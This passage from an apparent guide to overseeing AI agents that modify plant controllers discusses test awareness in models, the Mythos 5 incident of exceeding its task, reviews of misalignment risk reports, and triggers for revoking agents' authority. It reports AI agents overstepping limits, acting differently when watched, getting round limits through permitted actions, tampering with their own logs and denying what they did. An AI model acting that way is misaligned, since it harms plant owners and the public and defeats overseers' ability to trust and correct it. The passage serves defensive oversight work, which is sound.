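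Changes to the instructions, the tools or the software that summarises the agent's notes need the same treatment. The agents that Ying and colleagues tested began to break their limits when only the summary had changed.

Refusing every update to the agent is also unsafe. Like the controllers the agent was supposed to patch, the old version may have known weaknesses, and its supplier may stop supporting it.

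### Agents that suspect a test

Many models now detect when somebody is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

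A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for cases where the model did act on it by examining its internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

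Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Mythos 5, went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A plant's owner can expect the improvement to carry over to live equipment if it came from training, but it may disappear outside the test if it came from awareness.

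An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become less careful. If it mistakes a live plant for an exercise, it may see no harm in trying a risky command.

The watching stage avoids part of this problem because the readings are real. An owner could go further and let the agent send commands normally while the gateway records and discards them. This works for only one command per incident, since an agent that closes a valve and sees the level keep rising has good reason to suspect that its command was not carried out.

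Comparing the agent's behavior on the twin with its behavior on the live plant also helps. Suppose it makes no forbidden requests in 300 tasks on the twin and nine in 300 similar tasks on the live plant. If the true rates were equal, nine forbidden requests would all occur on the live plant in only about one in 500 such comparisons. The owner should then stop relying on results from the twin until engineers find the reason for the difference.

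### What an outside reviewer can add

Few waterworks could evaluate an advanced AI model themselves, so they may look to independent reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what the models' developers intend.

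The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

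The distinction between a safe agent and a weak one also matters at a plant. An agent may have a clean record because it never worked out how to get past the gateway, and its next version might find a way.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The review covered the models of mid-July but did not appear until 20 October, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

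Giving reviewers more access does not settle every question. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk had been low but says the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because a company and its reviewer can disagree about this even afterwards, a plant should write its own thresholds as numbers before the agent starts work.

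None of these reviews tested whether an agent can safely change a PLC, so a supplier who presents one as a safety certificate for a plant is overstating what it shows. The plant needs its own reviewer who understands the process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. By that standard, a consultant with shares in the agent's supplier would not qualify.

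### Taking authority away

An agent's authority should shrink faster than it grows, because one failure carries much more information than one success. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good, failing in 0.1% of changes, or bad, failing in 5%. A successful change raises the odds that it is good by a factor of 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. A failure raises the odds that it is bad by a factor of 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, so it takes 78 successful changes to offset one failure.

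The owner should decide in advance what evidence will lead them to withdraw the agent's authority, since a manager who has come to depend on the agent will find reasons to keep it running.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A harmful change | Suspend that class of change at every site with the same version until engineers know the cause |
| A request outside the agent's limits | Investigate; after a second one, allow only approved changes |
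| Permitted actions that together get round a limit | Allow only approved changes |
| An attempt to alter its own limits, alarms or logs | Revoke all its credentials |
| A denial of something that an independent log shows it did | Revoke all its credentials |
| An update to the model, instructions or tools | Return to watching until the new version passes |
| New equipment or connections in the plant | Suspend the affected actions until engineers have checked them again |
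| Loss of the gateway, the monitoring or a standby unit | Suspend the actions that depend on it |

The third trigger covers what UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls an unsanctioned strategy, as distinct from a mistake or an unauthorised action. An agent that renews a one-hour block all night would be one example. A premature report of success is not a trigger, because agents make that mistake so often that the owner should just count the change as failed.

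UK AISI's response to the Mythos 5 incident is a useful model for withdrawing and restoring authority. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design. AISI met these conditions and resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. A plant could set similar conditions for each trigger, and bring the agent back with authority one stage lower than before.

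Withdrawing an agent's authority works only if the plant can run without the agent. Staff have to rehearse revoking its credentials, and some engineers have to keep making changes themselves so that they still know how. Attackers may also learn what triggers a withdrawal. An intruder who provokes the agent into making two forbidden requests could get its authority reduced just before an attack. Blunt emergency actions, such as disconnecting the plant from the internet, should therefore also be possible without the agent.

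### Who answers for a harmful change

Regulators will normally turn to the plant's owner first, because the grid, nuclear and chemical rules all make the owner responsible for controlling changes, and an agent cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. Whether the owner can recover its losses from the agent's supplier depends on their contract and the local law.

Within the company, whoever signs a standing authorisation should be accountable for everything it permits, including the worst permitted action at the worst moment. The signer should therefore be a named official, comparable to NERC's CIP Senior Manager. A reviewer should be accountable only for what they could have caught from the information on the screen in the time available. The contract should make the supplier accountable for unannounced updates.

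None of this works if nobody can establish what happened. As the subtitle of Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, puts it, unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. An investigator at a plant would need:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the gateway's rules
- everything in the agent's context when it decided, including any summary of earlier work
- the raw sensor readings, from a source the agent could not alter
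- every request the agent made, including the refused ones
- what each approver saw, and for how long
- the configuration before and after the change
- the levels, flows and pressures throughout, timed by the same clock as the commands

The record should also include the agent's written reasoning, but it deserves less weight than the commands and readings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

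Records of an agent's actions have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered months later. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's cyber exercises dated from January 2026, but the company did not identify the relevant transcripts until August. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed them, and it then widened the search to about 481 million. A plant that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the January records by then. Indexing the logs by the equipment each agent could reach would also help investigators find every session that might have affected a particular pump.

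Rolling back a change can destroy evidence, as it did on the Olympic pipeline. The gateway should save a copy of the faulty configuration before it allows a rollback. If a controller has to stop for a complete backup, engineers should save a copy of the new program before installing it.
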